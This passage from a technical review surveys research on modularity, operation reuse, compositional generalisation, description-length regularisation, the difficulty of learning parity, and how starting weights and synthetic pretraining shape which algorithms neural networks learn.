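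Separate modules are therefore useful if they are assigned correctly, but training on the task loss alone did not achieve this. Mittal and colleagues conclude that modular networks need further inductive biases, such as a penalty for using modules unevenly.

Built-in modules do not remove the routing problem either. Csordás and colleagues point out that such modules usually exchange information as one vector of fixed size. If that vector holds several numbers, a module must select the right ones as well as operate on them, so an adder for the first two numbers cannot add the next two. An ordinary transformer also cannot always reuse an operation. It can use one multiplier for both products in a × b + c × d, because it can compute them at different positions in the same layer. But in a × b × c, the second product depends on the first, so the transformer computes it in a later layer with different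 weights.

### Separating routing from transformation

Two of the same researchers later designed an architecture around routing. *The Neural Data Router* (Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) starts from a looped transformer, so every operation is available at every step. It adds two mechanisms that control when and from where data move, rather than giving each operation its own module.

A *copy gate* lets each position wait its turn. Let $h_t$ be the state at some position after $t$ steps and $u_{t+1}$ the result that the block proposes. The new state is

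$$h_{t+1} = g \odot u_{t+1} + (1-g)\odot h_t.$$

If the gate $g$ is 0, the network copies the old state unchanged. The gates start only about 5% open, so copying is the default. For ((4 × 7) + 2) modulo 10, this lets the network delay the addition until the multiplication has produced 8, and then add 2 to get 0.

*Geometric attention* selects the nearest match instead of averaging over all matches. If $P_{ij}$ is the probability that position $j$ is what position $i$ needs, the attention weight is

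$$A_{ij} = P_{ij}\prod_{k \text{ closer to } i \text{ than } j} (1-P_{ik}).$$

When two positions each match with probability 0.9 and no others match, the nearer one gets a weight of 0.9 and the farther one gets 0.09. For these probabilities, the weights depend only on which position is nearer, so the unfamiliar distances in longer inputs do not change them.

The tests used three tasks. In *table lookup*, the network applies a sequence of arbitrary functions to one of eight symbols, with up to five functions in training and nine or ten in the test. The input lists the functions either in the order they are applied or in reverse. The arithmetic task uses nested additions and multiplications modulo 10, and ListOps uses nested operations on lists, such as taking the maximum or median. In both, training examples were up to five operations deep and test examples were seven or eight deep. The table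 gives test accuracy.

| Network | Lookup, in order | Lookup, reversed | Arithmetic | ListOps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 100% | 22% | 74% | 71% |
| LSTM reading in both directions | 100% | 100% | 82% | 57% |
| Transformer, relative positions | 23% | 13% | 77% | 79% |
| Neural Data Router | 100% | 100% | 98% | 99% |

The ordinary transformer in the lookup test was also looped, so sharing weights alone achieved little. With the copy gate, it scored 99% on the ordered version but 19% on the reversed one. Geometric attention without the gate scored about 15% on both. Combining the gate with geometric attention worked because each solved a different part of the routing problem.

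This is evidence of reuse, since the same weights carry out every step. In the examples the researchers inspected, the gates opened one after another as results became available. It also suggests that a network doesn't need a separate module for each operation if it can bring the right data to shared weights at the right time. However, the tests went only to twice the training length, and the network needs at least as many layers as the longest chain of dependent operations. The two mechanisms also suit tasks in which the relevant item is usually the nearest match.

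### Specialisation without built-in modules

Sometimes a change to training is enough to make modules form. In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025) trained an ordinary feedforward network to compute a different function of each of four input numbers. The ideal network has four separate channels, but the network produced by standard training mixed the inputs and then separated them again. Four separate channels formed when the units had random noise that grew with their activity, as it does in biological neurons. Random noise of constant strength did not have this effect.

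The reason is that a network with mixed channels must cancel out the irrelevant inputs exactly, and noise disturbs the cancellation. Qian and colleagues turned this into a penalty that needs no noise. For a unit with activity $h$ and outgoing weights $W$, it adds up

$$W^2\,|h|^{\alpha}.$$

With $\alpha = 0$, this is ordinary weight decay, which penalises large weights. It does not favour separate channels, because a network can mix the signals without changing the sum of its squared weights. With $\alpha = 1$ or 2, the penalty is high for active units with strong outgoing connections, and the network separates the channels. The effect was strong with ReLU and weak with activation functions that level off.

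Even with the penalty, discovering modules takes many examples. If one function takes $m$ examples to learn, the researchers estimate that finding the structure of $D$ independent functions takes on the order of $D m^D$ examples. For $m = 10$ and $D = 4$, that is 40,000, whereas a learner that already knew the structure would need about ten. Networks that started out modular generalised far beyond their training data. The experiment shows specialisation, but it could not test reuse because the four functions were all different.

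Large language models also seem to develop specialised groups of neurons without being designed to. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, studied six models with 24 to 123 billion weights on 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each problem had two versions with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They estimated each neuron's importance by multiplying the change in its activity between the two versions by the effect of its activity on the answer. They then compared the most important 0.1% of neurons for each pair of tasks.

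Overlap, measured as shared neurons divided by all neurons in either set, averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. Interfering with one task's top neurons lowered accuracy by an average of 25.9 percentage points on other tasks in its domain and 2.5 points on tasks in other domains. GPT-2, which could not do the reasoning tasks, separated language from everything else but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning from each other.

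This is good causal evidence of specialisation, at least among the most important neurons. With the top 5% instead of the top 0.1%, overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% across them. The domains are also very broad. "Formal reasoning" includes arithmetic, logic and code, so a domain's neurons are not a module for a single operation.

Arithmetic problems written in digits and in words, such as "132 − 129" and "one hundred thirty-two minus one hundred twenty-nine", relied on some of the same neurons, which hints at reuse. But shared neurons do not necessarily mean shared weights, and the study did not include a test like double addition, where the same operation occurs in two places.

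### Can scale replace modules?

If extra capacity lets a network learn the same operation twice, larger networks might reuse operations less. Some early results fit this. In *Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models* (2022), larger models trained on SCAN tended to do worse on new combinations, although models of all sizes were almost perfect on a random test set. The problem shrank when the training data contained a larger number of basic commands like "jump".

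Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, found the opposite trend with enough varied data. Their main tasks combine up to $K$ of $M$ modules. Each module is a matrix $\Theta_k$, and a task adds up the chosen matrices with strengths $z_k$ to define a small network:

$$f_z(x) = \Omega\,\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k z_k \Theta_k x\Big).$$

Choosing three of sixteen modules gives 560 combinations, before counting different strengths. A plain multilayer perceptron received $x$ and a task description, and was tested on combinations it had not seen. Performance improved with both the number of training tasks and the size of the network. The number of training tasks needed grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks.

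With sixteen modules and up to three per task, the networks explained 95% to 100% of the variation in the correct outputs, depending on how the researchers described the task. The figure was 97% even when the description consisted only of examples. In that case, a linear readout could not recover the chosen modules from the input but could do so quite accurately from the network's third layer, so the network had apparently computed which modules were involved.

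The training data had to include every module, and the modules could not fall into separate groups that never occurred together. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, likewise found with images that diverse data, rather than more data alone, drives compositional generalisation.

Success on new combinations is the kind of behavioural evidence for reuse that Evans proposed, because a network that memorised each combination separately would fail. Redhardt and colleagues also proved that a network can approximate any task in such a family with a number of neurons that grows only linearly with $M$, whereas memorising all the tasks takes exponentially many. The proof concerns what networks can represent, and neither it nor the readout shows that the trained networks use one set of weights per module. The modules' matrices in these tasks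 are also just added together, so no module has to pass its output to another. Csordás and colleagues found that kind of routing hard to learn.

Scale has helped less where operations have to build on each other. *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026) reports on language models fine-tuned with 100 suitable examples of depth 2. Given 64 attempts per problem, a model with 4 billion weights solved 17.0% of new problems of depth 2, and one with 32 billion solved 25.4%. Models of every size stayed near zero when trained only on problems of depth 1. At depth 3, the smaller model solved 1.4% and the larger one 1.2%.

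## If a network can express a rule, will training find it?

The networks that learned addition twice could have used one shared adder, but training did not produce one. A failure like this can come from the architecture, the loss function or the optimiser. To separate these causes, researchers have set a network's weights by hand so that it follows a rule exactly, then checked whether training reaches that solution, or keeps it when started there.

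### A hand-built counter

Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, used a small LSTM that reads a string one symbol at a time and predicts the next. Each string is some number of *a*'s followed by the same number of *b*'s. A hand-built version of the network works on strings of any length because one memory cell adds 1 for every *a* and subtracts 1 for every *b*, and the string must end when the count returns to zero.

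They then trained LSTMs of the same size in 3,360 configurations, varying the amount of data, the starting weights and the safeguards against overfitting. The best network was trained on strings with up to 21 *a*'s. It was correct up to 72 *a*'s and failed at 73, where it began to accept strings with one *b* too few because its count had leaked. On strings with up to 1,500 *a*'s, it got 77.3% of the predictable symbols right.

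A longer search might not have helped, because the loss function did not favour the correct network. On the training strings, both networks had a loss of about 0.358, and one trained without early stopping had a slightly lower loss. A finite sample never has exactly the frequencies of the grammar that produced it, so a network can lower its training loss slightly by fitting chance variations in the sample.

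The usual remedy is a penalty on large weights. L1 adds up the absolute values of all the weights, and L2 adds up their squares. But the hand-built counter needs large weights, because values of 127 and 254 keep its gates fully open or shut, which preserves the count. With the weakest L1 penalty tested, the lowest total loss near the hand-built network was 250, compared with 16.7 near the trained one. A perfect optimiser would therefore have moved away from the correct solution.

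### Counting bits instead of adding up weights

The alternative is to minimise description length. If $H$ is the network and $D$ the data, the objective is

$$|H| + |D:H|,$$

where $|H|$ is the number of bits needed to write down the network and $|D:H|$ the number needed to write down the data with the help of its predictions. The second term is the ordinary training loss. For the first, Lan and colleagues write each weight as a fraction. A whole number with $k$ binary digits takes $2k+1$ bits, and the sign takes one more. The weight 127, or 127/1, then costs 19 bits, while 0.02234, or 1117/50,000, costs 57. L1 ranks them the other way round and charges over 5,000 times as much for 127. Under description length, the hand-built counter scored about 3,900 and the trained network about 5,900.

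In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) extended the test to six languages, including balanced brackets, nested sums and a fragment of English. They call an exactly correct network *golden*. They took some golden networks from earlier searches and built others by hand.

Two of their experiments used a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to a population of networks and keeps those that score better. In one, the starting population included a golden network, and the algorithm could change both the wiring and the weights. In the other, every network started out golden, and the algorithm could change only the weights. A third experiment trained golden networks by gradient descent. The table shows how far the final test loss exceeded the theoretical minimum for balanced brackets of one kind.

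| Objective | Genetic search, wiring can change | Genetic search, wiring fixed | Gradient descent, wiring fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description length | 0.1% | 0.1% | not possible |
| Loss with L1 | 7.5% | 1.1% | 5.0% |
| Loss with L2 | 10.7% | 1.2% | 4.4% |
| Loss with neither | 15.1% | 1.3% | 1.0% |

The largest gaps come from the search that could rewire the network, so they don't show what happens within one architecture. When the wiring was fixed, the ranking was the same but the drift was much smaller. The drift was larger on a harder language with two kinds of brackets, where the fixed-wiring search ended 2.8% above the minimum with L1, 11.2% with L2, 19.5% with neither, and 0.0% with description length.

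The gradient descent runs used a different golden network, which started 0.8% above the minimum. Training without a penalty moved it only to 1.0% above, so these runs are better evidence against L1 and L2 than against the plain training loss. The bracket tests used strings of at most ten symbols, although training strings could have up to 200. The percentages therefore measure how closely a network matches the grammar's probabilities rather than how well it handles longer strings.

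Minimizing description length can also lead to a wrong network. With two kinds of brackets and free wiring, the search replaced the golden network of 579 bits with one of 327 bits whose test loss was 2.0% too high. The smaller network saved 252 bits and lengthened the encoding of the training data by only about 9 bits, so the total description length was shorter. With much more data, the same flaw would have lengthened the encoding by more than the 252 bits saved.

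### Why gradient descent cannot use this objective

Gradient descent needs an objective that changes smoothly, but the length of a code changes in jumps. Moving a weight from 0.1 to 0.1001, or 1001/10,000, lengthens its code from 13 bits to 51, and another tiny change may shorten it again. Genetic search can handle these jumps, but it is slow. Each of Abudy and colleagues' searches took up to two days on 252 processor cores, even though the networks were tiny by modern standards. The searches also included a golden network from the start. The results therefore show that a search minimizing description length usually keeps a good solution, but not that it would find one from scratch or that the method would work for a large transformer.

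Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, designed a version that does have a slope. It replaces each weight with a range of likely values. A weight is cheap if its exact value hardly matters, or if it lies near one of a few values that many weights share. They proved that, for large enough transformers, the best possible score is within a constant of what the shortest program would achieve, the ideal behind Kolmogorov complexity. They then tried the objective on parity, starting either from random weights or from weights compiled from a short program:

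| Starting weights | Objective | Bits for the network | Training accuracy | Accuracy on longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | ordinary loss | – | 100% | 56.4% |
| Random | description length | 2,800,000 | 100% | 60.4% |
| Compiled | description length | 870 | 100% | 100% |

In this case the objective clearly favours the right solution, but the optimiser did not find it. In a simpler network with the same problem, the shared values had merged into a single cluster, so precise weights incurred a large penalty. Shaw and colleagues suggest this merging as one possible cause of the failure.

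### Why parity is so hard to find

If each 0 is written as +1 and each 1 as −1, the parity of a set of bits is their product, which is +1 for an even number of 1s and −1 for an odd number. Suppose the learner has to discover which bits of a long string determine the answer, and the answer is $x_1x_2x_3$. The guess $x_1x_2$ includes two of the three bits, but it matches the answer only when $x_3$ is +1, which is half the time. Because even a nearly correct guess does no better than a coin flip, the slope of the loss gives almost no information about which bits to add.

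Gradient descent can't learn parities as a class in a number of steps polynomial in the number of bits. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) shows that false minima, where training gets stuck, are not necessarily the cause. It studies a network of small tables of numbers arranged in a tree, which can represent parity by using the XOR table at every node. No false minimum blocks the way to this solution, but from a half-learned state, every downhill path starts out almost flat, and flatter still as the number of bits grows.

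These results assume that the learner doesn't know which bits matter. Parity of all the bits is much easier to learn, at least for recurrent networks such as the LSTMs of Ebrahimi and colleagues. The choice of training inputs also matters. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) reports that earlier work showed that networks trained by gradient descent can learn parities when the inputs are not uniformly distributed.

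### A preference for low degree

Any function of such ±1 bits is a sum of products of bits, and its *degree* is the number of bits in the longest product. For instance, the majority of three bits is $\tfrac12(x_1+x_2+x_3-x_1x_2x_3)$, which has degree 3. Parity of $n$ bits has degree $n$, the highest possible. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues proposed in *Learning to Reason with Neural Networks* (2022) that gradient descent on logical functions tends towards solutions of low degree.

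They examined this further by withholding a whole region of inputs from training, in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (2024). Take the parity of four bits, and suppose the training data contains every string with at most two 1s. If $m$ is the number of 1s, the function $2m^2-4m+1$ fits all the data and has degree 2 instead of 4. The last two columns are strings that training left out:

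| Number of 1s | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Lowest-degree function that fits | 1 | −1 | 1 | 7 | 17 |

If the parity involves $k$ bits and the training strings contain at most $r$ 1s, the squared error of the lowest-degree solution is larger than $\binom{k-1}{r}^2$. More examples of the same kind would not reduce this error, because the training set already contains every string with at most $r$ 1s.

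Transformers behaved much as this predicts. In one experiment, the inputs were strings of fifteen bits and the target was the product of two of those bits, $x_1$ and $x_2$, but the training data included no strings where both were −1. The transformer learned almost exactly $x_1+x_2-1$, which is right for the three combinations it saw but gives −3 for the fourth, where the product is +1. The proofs cover only simpler models, such as certain linear networks, and ordinary feedforward networks showed the preference more weakly.

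The preference can also be useful. Abbe and colleagues trained networks first on strings with few 1s and then gradually added strings with more. This helped the networks learn long products more efficiently, although only the order of the data had changed.

### When one bit can reverse the answer

The *sensitivity* of a function at a string of bits is the number of positions where flipping the bit would change the answer. Averaged over all strings of $n$ bits, it is $n$ for parity, roughly $\sqrt n$ for majority, and 1 for naming the first bit. Hahn and Rofin (2024) used this measure in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* to explain why transformers have so much trouble with parity.

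Attention averages over positions, so one bit among many typically shifts the result only slightly. To reverse its answer, a transformer has to magnify that shift. It can do this through layer normalisation, a step that divides the numbers at a position by their spread, if the spread is close to zero. But the same step also magnifies any small error in the weights. Hahn and Rofin proved that a sufficiently wide transformer $T$ with weights $\theta$ and answers of ±1 satisfies

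$$\lim_{\rho\to0}\ \liminf_{n\to\infty}\ \mathbb{E}\big[(T_{\theta+\Delta}(x)-T_\theta(x))^2\big]\ \ge\ \liminf_{n\to\infty}\frac{as_n}{n}\ -\ L\,e^{-\Omega(d)}.$$

Here $\Delta$ is a random change of size $\rho$ to the weights, $as_n$ is the average sensitivity, $L$ is the number of layers and $d$ is the width. The last term is small in wide networks. For parity, $as_n/n$ is 1, so even a tiny change to the weights makes many answers wrong once the strings are long enough. For majority, the ratio tends to 0 and the theorem predicts no such problem. A transformer that computes parity at every length is therefore at an extremely sharp minimum of the loss, and if training stops slightly away from that minimum, the model will still fail on long inputs.

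Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits. The loss valleys narrowed steadily with length for parity, but not for majority or the first bit. With 25-bit parity, the loss dropped to zero just as the valley suddenly narrowed. When the model wrote out a running parity, each step depended on only a few symbols, and the valley stayed wide even at about 300 bits. This is another reason written steps help. But the theorem describes the shape of the loss for very long inputs, not the path training takes.

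*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) proves that a transformer with random weights, as at the start of training, almost certainly computes a function that has some strings of sensitivity zero, once strings are long enough. Parity has no such strings, so the weights that compute it at every length take up zero volume. The paper concludes that parity is unlearnable, which seems too strong. The line that best fits a set of points also takes up zero volume in the space of all lines, yet gradient descent approaches it easily. The paper's criterion also rules out learning to name the first bit of long strings, a task that earlier experiments found transformers learn well.

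### Two ways to sort a list

Training can also produce different algorithms from the same architecture, data, loss and optimiser. Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, trained two-layer transformers without positional encodings to put 16 different numbers in ascending order. All of them learned to sort lists of that length. The researchers then switched off attention in the second layer. Some networks still sorted perfectly, so they had been using only the first layer's attention, while the others failed almost completely. Only the networks that used attention in both layers could sort longer lists, and they did so almost perfectly.

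To write the next number, a network has to find the smallest number in the list above the one it has just written. If the numbers come from 1 to 128, neighbours in a sorted list are about 8 apart on average when the list has 16 numbers, but only about 2 apart when it has 64. The single-stage networks spread their attention over several nearby candidates, and they failed on lists of consecutive numbers even when the lists were short. Random lists of 16 are rarely this crowded, so training almost never exposed the flaw, even though it was present within the training length.

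In the two-stage networks, the first layer mostly handled numbers that lie close together, and the second handled wider gaps. The first layer also seemed to give the second an upper limit for the next number, which left fewer candidates.

The starting weights determined which algorithm a network learned. When both layers started at a scale of 0.01, 26 of 100 networks learned the two-stage algorithm. All of them learned it when the second layer's scale was raised to 0.013, and none did when the first layer's was raised to 0.012 instead. A likely reason is that the layer with larger starting weights develops first, and once the first layer can do the task alone, training puts no pressure on the second to contribute. Network width also mattered. In another set of runs, every network of width 32 learned the two-stage algorithm, but none of width 80 did.

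On the task of finding the smallest number in a list, single-stage networks generalised better than two-stage ones, so using more layers is not always safer. The two-stage networks went wrong when many values lay close to the minimum, which happens more often in longer lists.

### Which algorithms can a very wide transformer capture?

Davidovich and Ringel (2026), in *Algorithmic Task Capture, Computational Complexity, and Inductive Bias of Infinite Transformers*, wanted a sharper test of whether a network has learned an algorithm. They train a transformer on problems up to size $T_0$ and then allow it at most

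$$C_0\,\log(T/T_0)$$

more examples to stay accurate at size $T$. A transformer *captures* the task if this is enough at every size. Each doubling of the size may therefore cost only the same fixed number of examples. Davidovich and Ringel include this allowance because attention spreads more thinly over longer inputs and may need a small adjustment. If the number of new examples grew much faster, the network could simply be relearning the task at each size.

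Their theory concerns infinitely wide transformers, which can represent practically any function, so expressivity is not the limit. They showed that a computer can calculate such a network's answer in time that grows only slightly faster than $T^3$. If the network captured a task, this calculation would solve most instances of the task in that time, so the network cannot capture a task that no algorithm can solve that fast. The limit falls to about $T^2$ under their assumption about how quickly finite networks approach the infinite case.

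In experiments, transformers captured sorting and looking up what followed an earlier occurrence of a symbol. On average, they also captured searching for a three-symbol string. They did not capture parsing with a grammar, finding shortest paths in a graph, or finding the minimum cut that splits a graph in two. The theory predicts only the failure on parsing. Fast enough algorithms exist for the two graph tasks, yet even networks with 40 layers needed more and more examples as the graphs grew. Parity takes only one step per bit, so the theory's limit does not explain the failure on parity either.

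### Architecture, objective or optimiser?

The existence of weights that solve a task is a poor guide to whether training will find them. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) compared seven theories about transformers with trained models. Predictions that a task would be hard came true much more often than predictions that it would be easy, since predictions of ease often rest on hand-constructed weights. Even a correct prediction of failure can have the wrong explanation. Several theories predict failure on parity on the grounds that transformers cannot express it, but the transformers in these experiments could not even fit the training data, which points to a problem with optimisation.

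C-RASP, the counting language that predicted length generalisation well in other cases, wrongly predicted that a task with several successive lookups would be hard. Small transformers learned the task and generalised to longer inputs. C-RASP treats attention as a plain average, so it leaves out attention's ability to look up a symbol by its content.

Training misses the hand-built counter mainly because of the objective, since the usual penalties rank a correct network below a faulty one with the same wiring. With Shaw and colleagues' transformer, the optimiser failed to find a solution that the objective strongly favours. How hard a solution is to find also depends on the architecture. LSTMs and transformers can both represent parity, but Ebrahimi and colleagues' LSTM learned it on strings where their transformer failed. Here the architecture matters mainly because it affects which solutions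 are easy to reach. It does not always determine the outcome, since a slightly different starting scale was enough to change the algorithm in the sorting networks.

The training data also limits what better objectives and optimisers can achieve, since no general method can determine how long the training strings must be. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) proves that even for one restricted class of transformers, any algorithm guaranteed to succeed needs training strings of exponential length.

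## Can starting weights and pretraining replace architecture?

A small change in the scale of the random starting weights changed which algorithm the sorting networks learned. Starting weights can also come from earlier training on other tasks, which can give a network a much more specific bias. If that bias can do everything a well-chosen architecture does, choosing what to train on first matters more than finding a better architecture.

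### One example, several rules

When a network starts from random weights, its behaviour on ambiguous data shows what its architecture favours before any teaching. In *What They Do When in Doubt*, Kharitonov and Chaabouni (2020) trained small networks on a single example. In one task, the example paired a string of *a*'s with a string of *b*'s twice as long. If ten *a*'s become twenty *b*'s, then twelve *a*'s could become 22 *b*'s (add ten), 24 (double) or 20 (always write twenty). The table shows how many of 100 LSTMs followed each rule perfectly on inputs up to three symbols shorter or longer than the example. The rest followed none perfectly.

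| Number of *a*'s in the example | Add | Double | Same output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 95 | 1 | 0 |
| 15 | 7 | 65 | 0 |
| 20 | 0 | 94 | 0 |

All the transformers and convolutional networks repeated the training output, whatever the length of the example. When the example paired forty *a*'s with forty *b*'s, every LSTM of this kind learned to write as many *b*'s as there were *a*'s, while at least 97% of the transformers always wrote forty *b*'s.

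Kharitonov and Chaabouni also measured how simple each rule is for a given network. They revealed the rule's answers a few at a time, retrained the network after each step, and added up how badly it predicted the next answer:

$$L = -\sum_{t} \log p_{t-1}(y_t \mid x_t).$$

Here $p_{t-1}$ is the probability the network assigned after training on the earlier answers. For the LSTMs trained on forty symbols, this description length was 0.01 for counting and 97.51 for the constant output. For transformers, it was above 113 for counting and below 12 for the constant output. Each architecture therefore acts as a different description language, and which rule is shorter depends on the architecture.

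LSTMs aren't the best choice for every rule, however. In another task, the networks learned 40 words and saw 36 of them combined with "thrice". On the remaining four words, 75% of the convolutional networks correctly tripled the output, 82% of the transformers ignored "thrice", and no LSTM followed either rule consistently. These tendencies are fairly stable. When Kharitonov and Chaabouni varied network size and other settings in 136 ways, preferences reversed only three times. But the counting tests went only ten symbols beyond the example.

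### Learning part of the wiring

Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, asked how much a transformer would gain from wiring fitted to a single task. They kept the overall design and changed its non-linear functions, chiefly the activation function $\phi$ in the feedforward layers:

$$x \leftarrow W'\phi(Wx+b)+b'.$$

Normally $\phi$ is a fixed curve such as GeLU. Teney and colleagues replaced it with a chain of straight segments and let training move the corner points up or down, so $\phi$ can approximate a smooth curve, a wave or a sudden step.

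In the first stage, they trained eight networks at once on the same task, each with its own weights but all sharing $\phi$. They trained the weights on most of the training data and $\phi$ on a held-out part, often 20%. This favours a function that helps networks generalise, rather than one that suits a particular set of weights. In the second stage, they froze $\phi$, discarded the weights and trained a new network as usual from random starting weights. Only the new function carries over, so any improvement at this stage must come from it.

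Networks with the new function learned four-digit addition and nested arithmetic modulo 7 two to three times faster than a well-tuned standard transformer. The standard networks fit the nested arithmetic training examples perfectly but did not reach full accuracy on new ones. The new function removed this gap and made results more consistent across random seeds.

Teney and colleagues used the function learned for one task to train networks on another. Across eight algorithmic tasks, the benefit rarely carried over, except between similar tasks such as addition and addition with reversed digits. Many combinations of function and task did worse than the standard transformer. Each run stopped after a fixed number of steps, so some of these worse results may reflect slower learning rather than lower final accuracy. On ordinary text and code, the gains were small but carried over much better between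 datasets.

Teney and colleagues tried to learn a function that would help with longer inputs. They trained the weights to copy strings of 2 to 10 symbols, trained the function on strings of up to 15 as well, and tested on strings of 16 to 20. The learned function improved accuracy in a version that already had a helpful positional encoding, but it did not solve the problem.

### Learning where to start

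Bencomo and colleagues did the reverse. They kept four standard architectures (multilayer perceptrons, convolutional networks, LSTMs and transformers) and learned the starting weights, training 430 models in all. Their method, Meta-SGD, presents the network with a stream of small tasks. For each task, the network takes one training step from the shared starting weights $\theta$:

$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha \odot \nabla L_{\text{train}}(\theta).$$

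The method then measures the error of $\theta'$ on other examples of the same task and reduces it by adjusting both $\theta$ and $\alpha$, which holds a separate step size for every weight. After training on many tasks, a single step from $\theta$ should be enough to learn a new task.

One family of tasks used 16 objects described by four yes-or-no features, such as red or blue and striped or solid. A concept is a rule such as "red and small", and the network has to work it out from a few labelled objects. The table gives the range of accuracies over all four architectures, with the objects shown as images or, except to the convolutional networks, as strings of bits:

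| Labelled examples | Random start, 200 steps | Meta-learned start, one step |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 63.5% to 73.4% | 82.3% to 85.8% |
| 10 | 77.5% to 85.9% | 93.5% to 94.7% |
| 15 | 85.9% to 90.8% | 95.5% to 96.5% |

With five examples, the worst architecture with meta-learned weights beat the best architecture without them by about nine percentage points. The gap between architectures also shrank from ten points to less than four. The test concepts were new, but they came from the same generator as the meta-training concepts.

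Modular arithmetic was a harder test. Each task was to learn the function $x \bmod m$ for whole numbers $x$ from 0 to 99, given slightly noisy values. Meta-training used odd moduli up to 39, and the test used even ones up to 40. With 20 examples, the meta-learned networks had mean squared errors between 0.9 and 2.5 on the new moduli, compared with 5 to 35 for random starts after ten steps. Each new modulus was next to at least one used in meta-training.

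Bencomo and colleagues then meta-trained on moduli 1 to 20 and tested on 21 to 40. The table shows mean squared errors when the examples included all 100 numbers, so the network had received a noisy answer to every question on the test:

| Network | Meta-learned start, old moduli | Meta-learned start, new moduli | Random start, new moduli, one step | Random start, new moduli, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
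| Multilayer perceptron (bits) | 0.10 | 52.4 | 40.6 | 25.1 |
| Convolutional (images) | 0.13 | 55.0 | 43.2 | 29.2 |
| LSTM (bits) | 0.02 | 112.8 | 37.6 | 21.8 |
| Transformer (bits) | 0.20 | 77.7 | 42.6 | 38.2 |

Always guessing each function's average value would give an error of roughly 80, so the LSTM did worse than a constant guess. In the example Bencomo and colleagues plotted, an LSTM kept producing curves that resembled those for the old moduli, despite clear evidence for a different one. The meta-learned networks took only one step and might have recovered with more. Still, all four did worse than networks with random starting weights given the same single step, so the learned bias hurt their performance.

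Architecture also mattered when the practice tasks were less representative. In a third experiment, networks had to tell apart 20 handwritten characters from unfamiliar alphabets, given five examples of each. After meta-training on 30 alphabets, convolutional networks scored 94.9% and transformers 89.6%. When meta-training used only the ancient alphabets, the convolutional networks fell to 89.8% and the transformers to 55.4%. The LSTMs reached 26.0% even with all 30 alphabets.

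Both studies fit a bias to a set of practice problems and then use it to learn something else. Teney and colleagues stored the bias in the activation function and obtained large gains from this change to the architecture. Bencomo and colleagues stored it in the starting weights and step sizes, and found that architecture made little difference once the starting weights were right. In both studies, the bias helped on problems close to the practice ones and often did harm further away. The choice of practice problems therefore seems to matter more than where the bias is stored.

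### Teaching a bias with invented data

Meta-learning takes a lot of computation because it has to calculate how the starting weights affect the result of a training step. Starting weights can be set with less computation by training the network on an invented task before the real one. *LIME* (Wu, Rabe and colleagues, 2021) did this for mathematical proofs. It generated random strings such as $A*A+B=C$, each with a list of substitutions. For example, substituting $a$ for $A$, $b$ for $B$ and $d+e$ for $C$ gives $a*a+b=d+e$. The network was given two of the three items (the string, the substitutions and the result) and had to produce the third. The symbols changed from example to example, so the network could not rely on any symbol having a fixed meaning.

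This pretraining took about two hours on one graphics processor and used data with no mathematical facts. Afterwards, a transformer's accuracy at supplying a missing statement in a formal proof rose from 20.4% to 26.9%. A transformer with an architecture designed for this task scored 22.8%. On a second benchmark, where the model must supply the next lemma in a proof and all the lemmas tested are absent from training, accuracy rose from 15.8% to 29.8%. On a third, the gain was at most 2.2 points.

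With one of the three versions of the task, the invented data helped the transformer more than the LSTMs. The transformer gained 6.3 points at supplying missing statements, while an LSTM gained 1.4 (from 5.5% to 6.9%) and an LSTM with attention gained 1.1 (from 12.3% to 13.4%). Wu and colleagues suggest that attention can learn many patterns of connection, which lets a transformer acquire biases that would otherwise require a change in architecture. They also caution that the three networks started from very different scores.

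It is doubtful that the networks learned anything specific to reasoning. Wu, Li and Liang (2022), in *Insights into Pre-training via Simpler Synthetic Tasks*, compared several kinds of pretraining on six tasks. On average, LIME gave 67% of the benefit of pretraining on natural data, and a much simpler task, deleting repeated symbols from a list, gave 65%. Starting weights that matched only the overall statistics of pretrained weights gave 39%, so a good part of the benefit may come from starting with weights at a better numerical scale.

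Scale does not explain every case, though. Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Pretraining*, pretrained two-layer transformers on the output of simple algorithms. When they shuffled the pretrained weights within each layer, which preserves their statistics, most of the benefit disappeared. Shuffling the symbols in the pretraining sequences also removed it. They then trained the networks on addition and sorting. The table gives the percentage of correct output symbols on new examples of the same size:

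| Pretraining | Addition, 5 digits | Reversed addition, 10 digits | Sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1 | 76.4 | 82.7 |
| Deleting repeats | 53.4 | 44.6 | 93.5 |
| Deleting repeats, attention weights only | 81.1 | 54.4 | 98.1 |
| Cellular automaton | 69.6 | 91.0 | 76.9 |
| Attention from deleting repeats, feedforward layers from the automaton | 80.3 | 82.9 | 99.4 |

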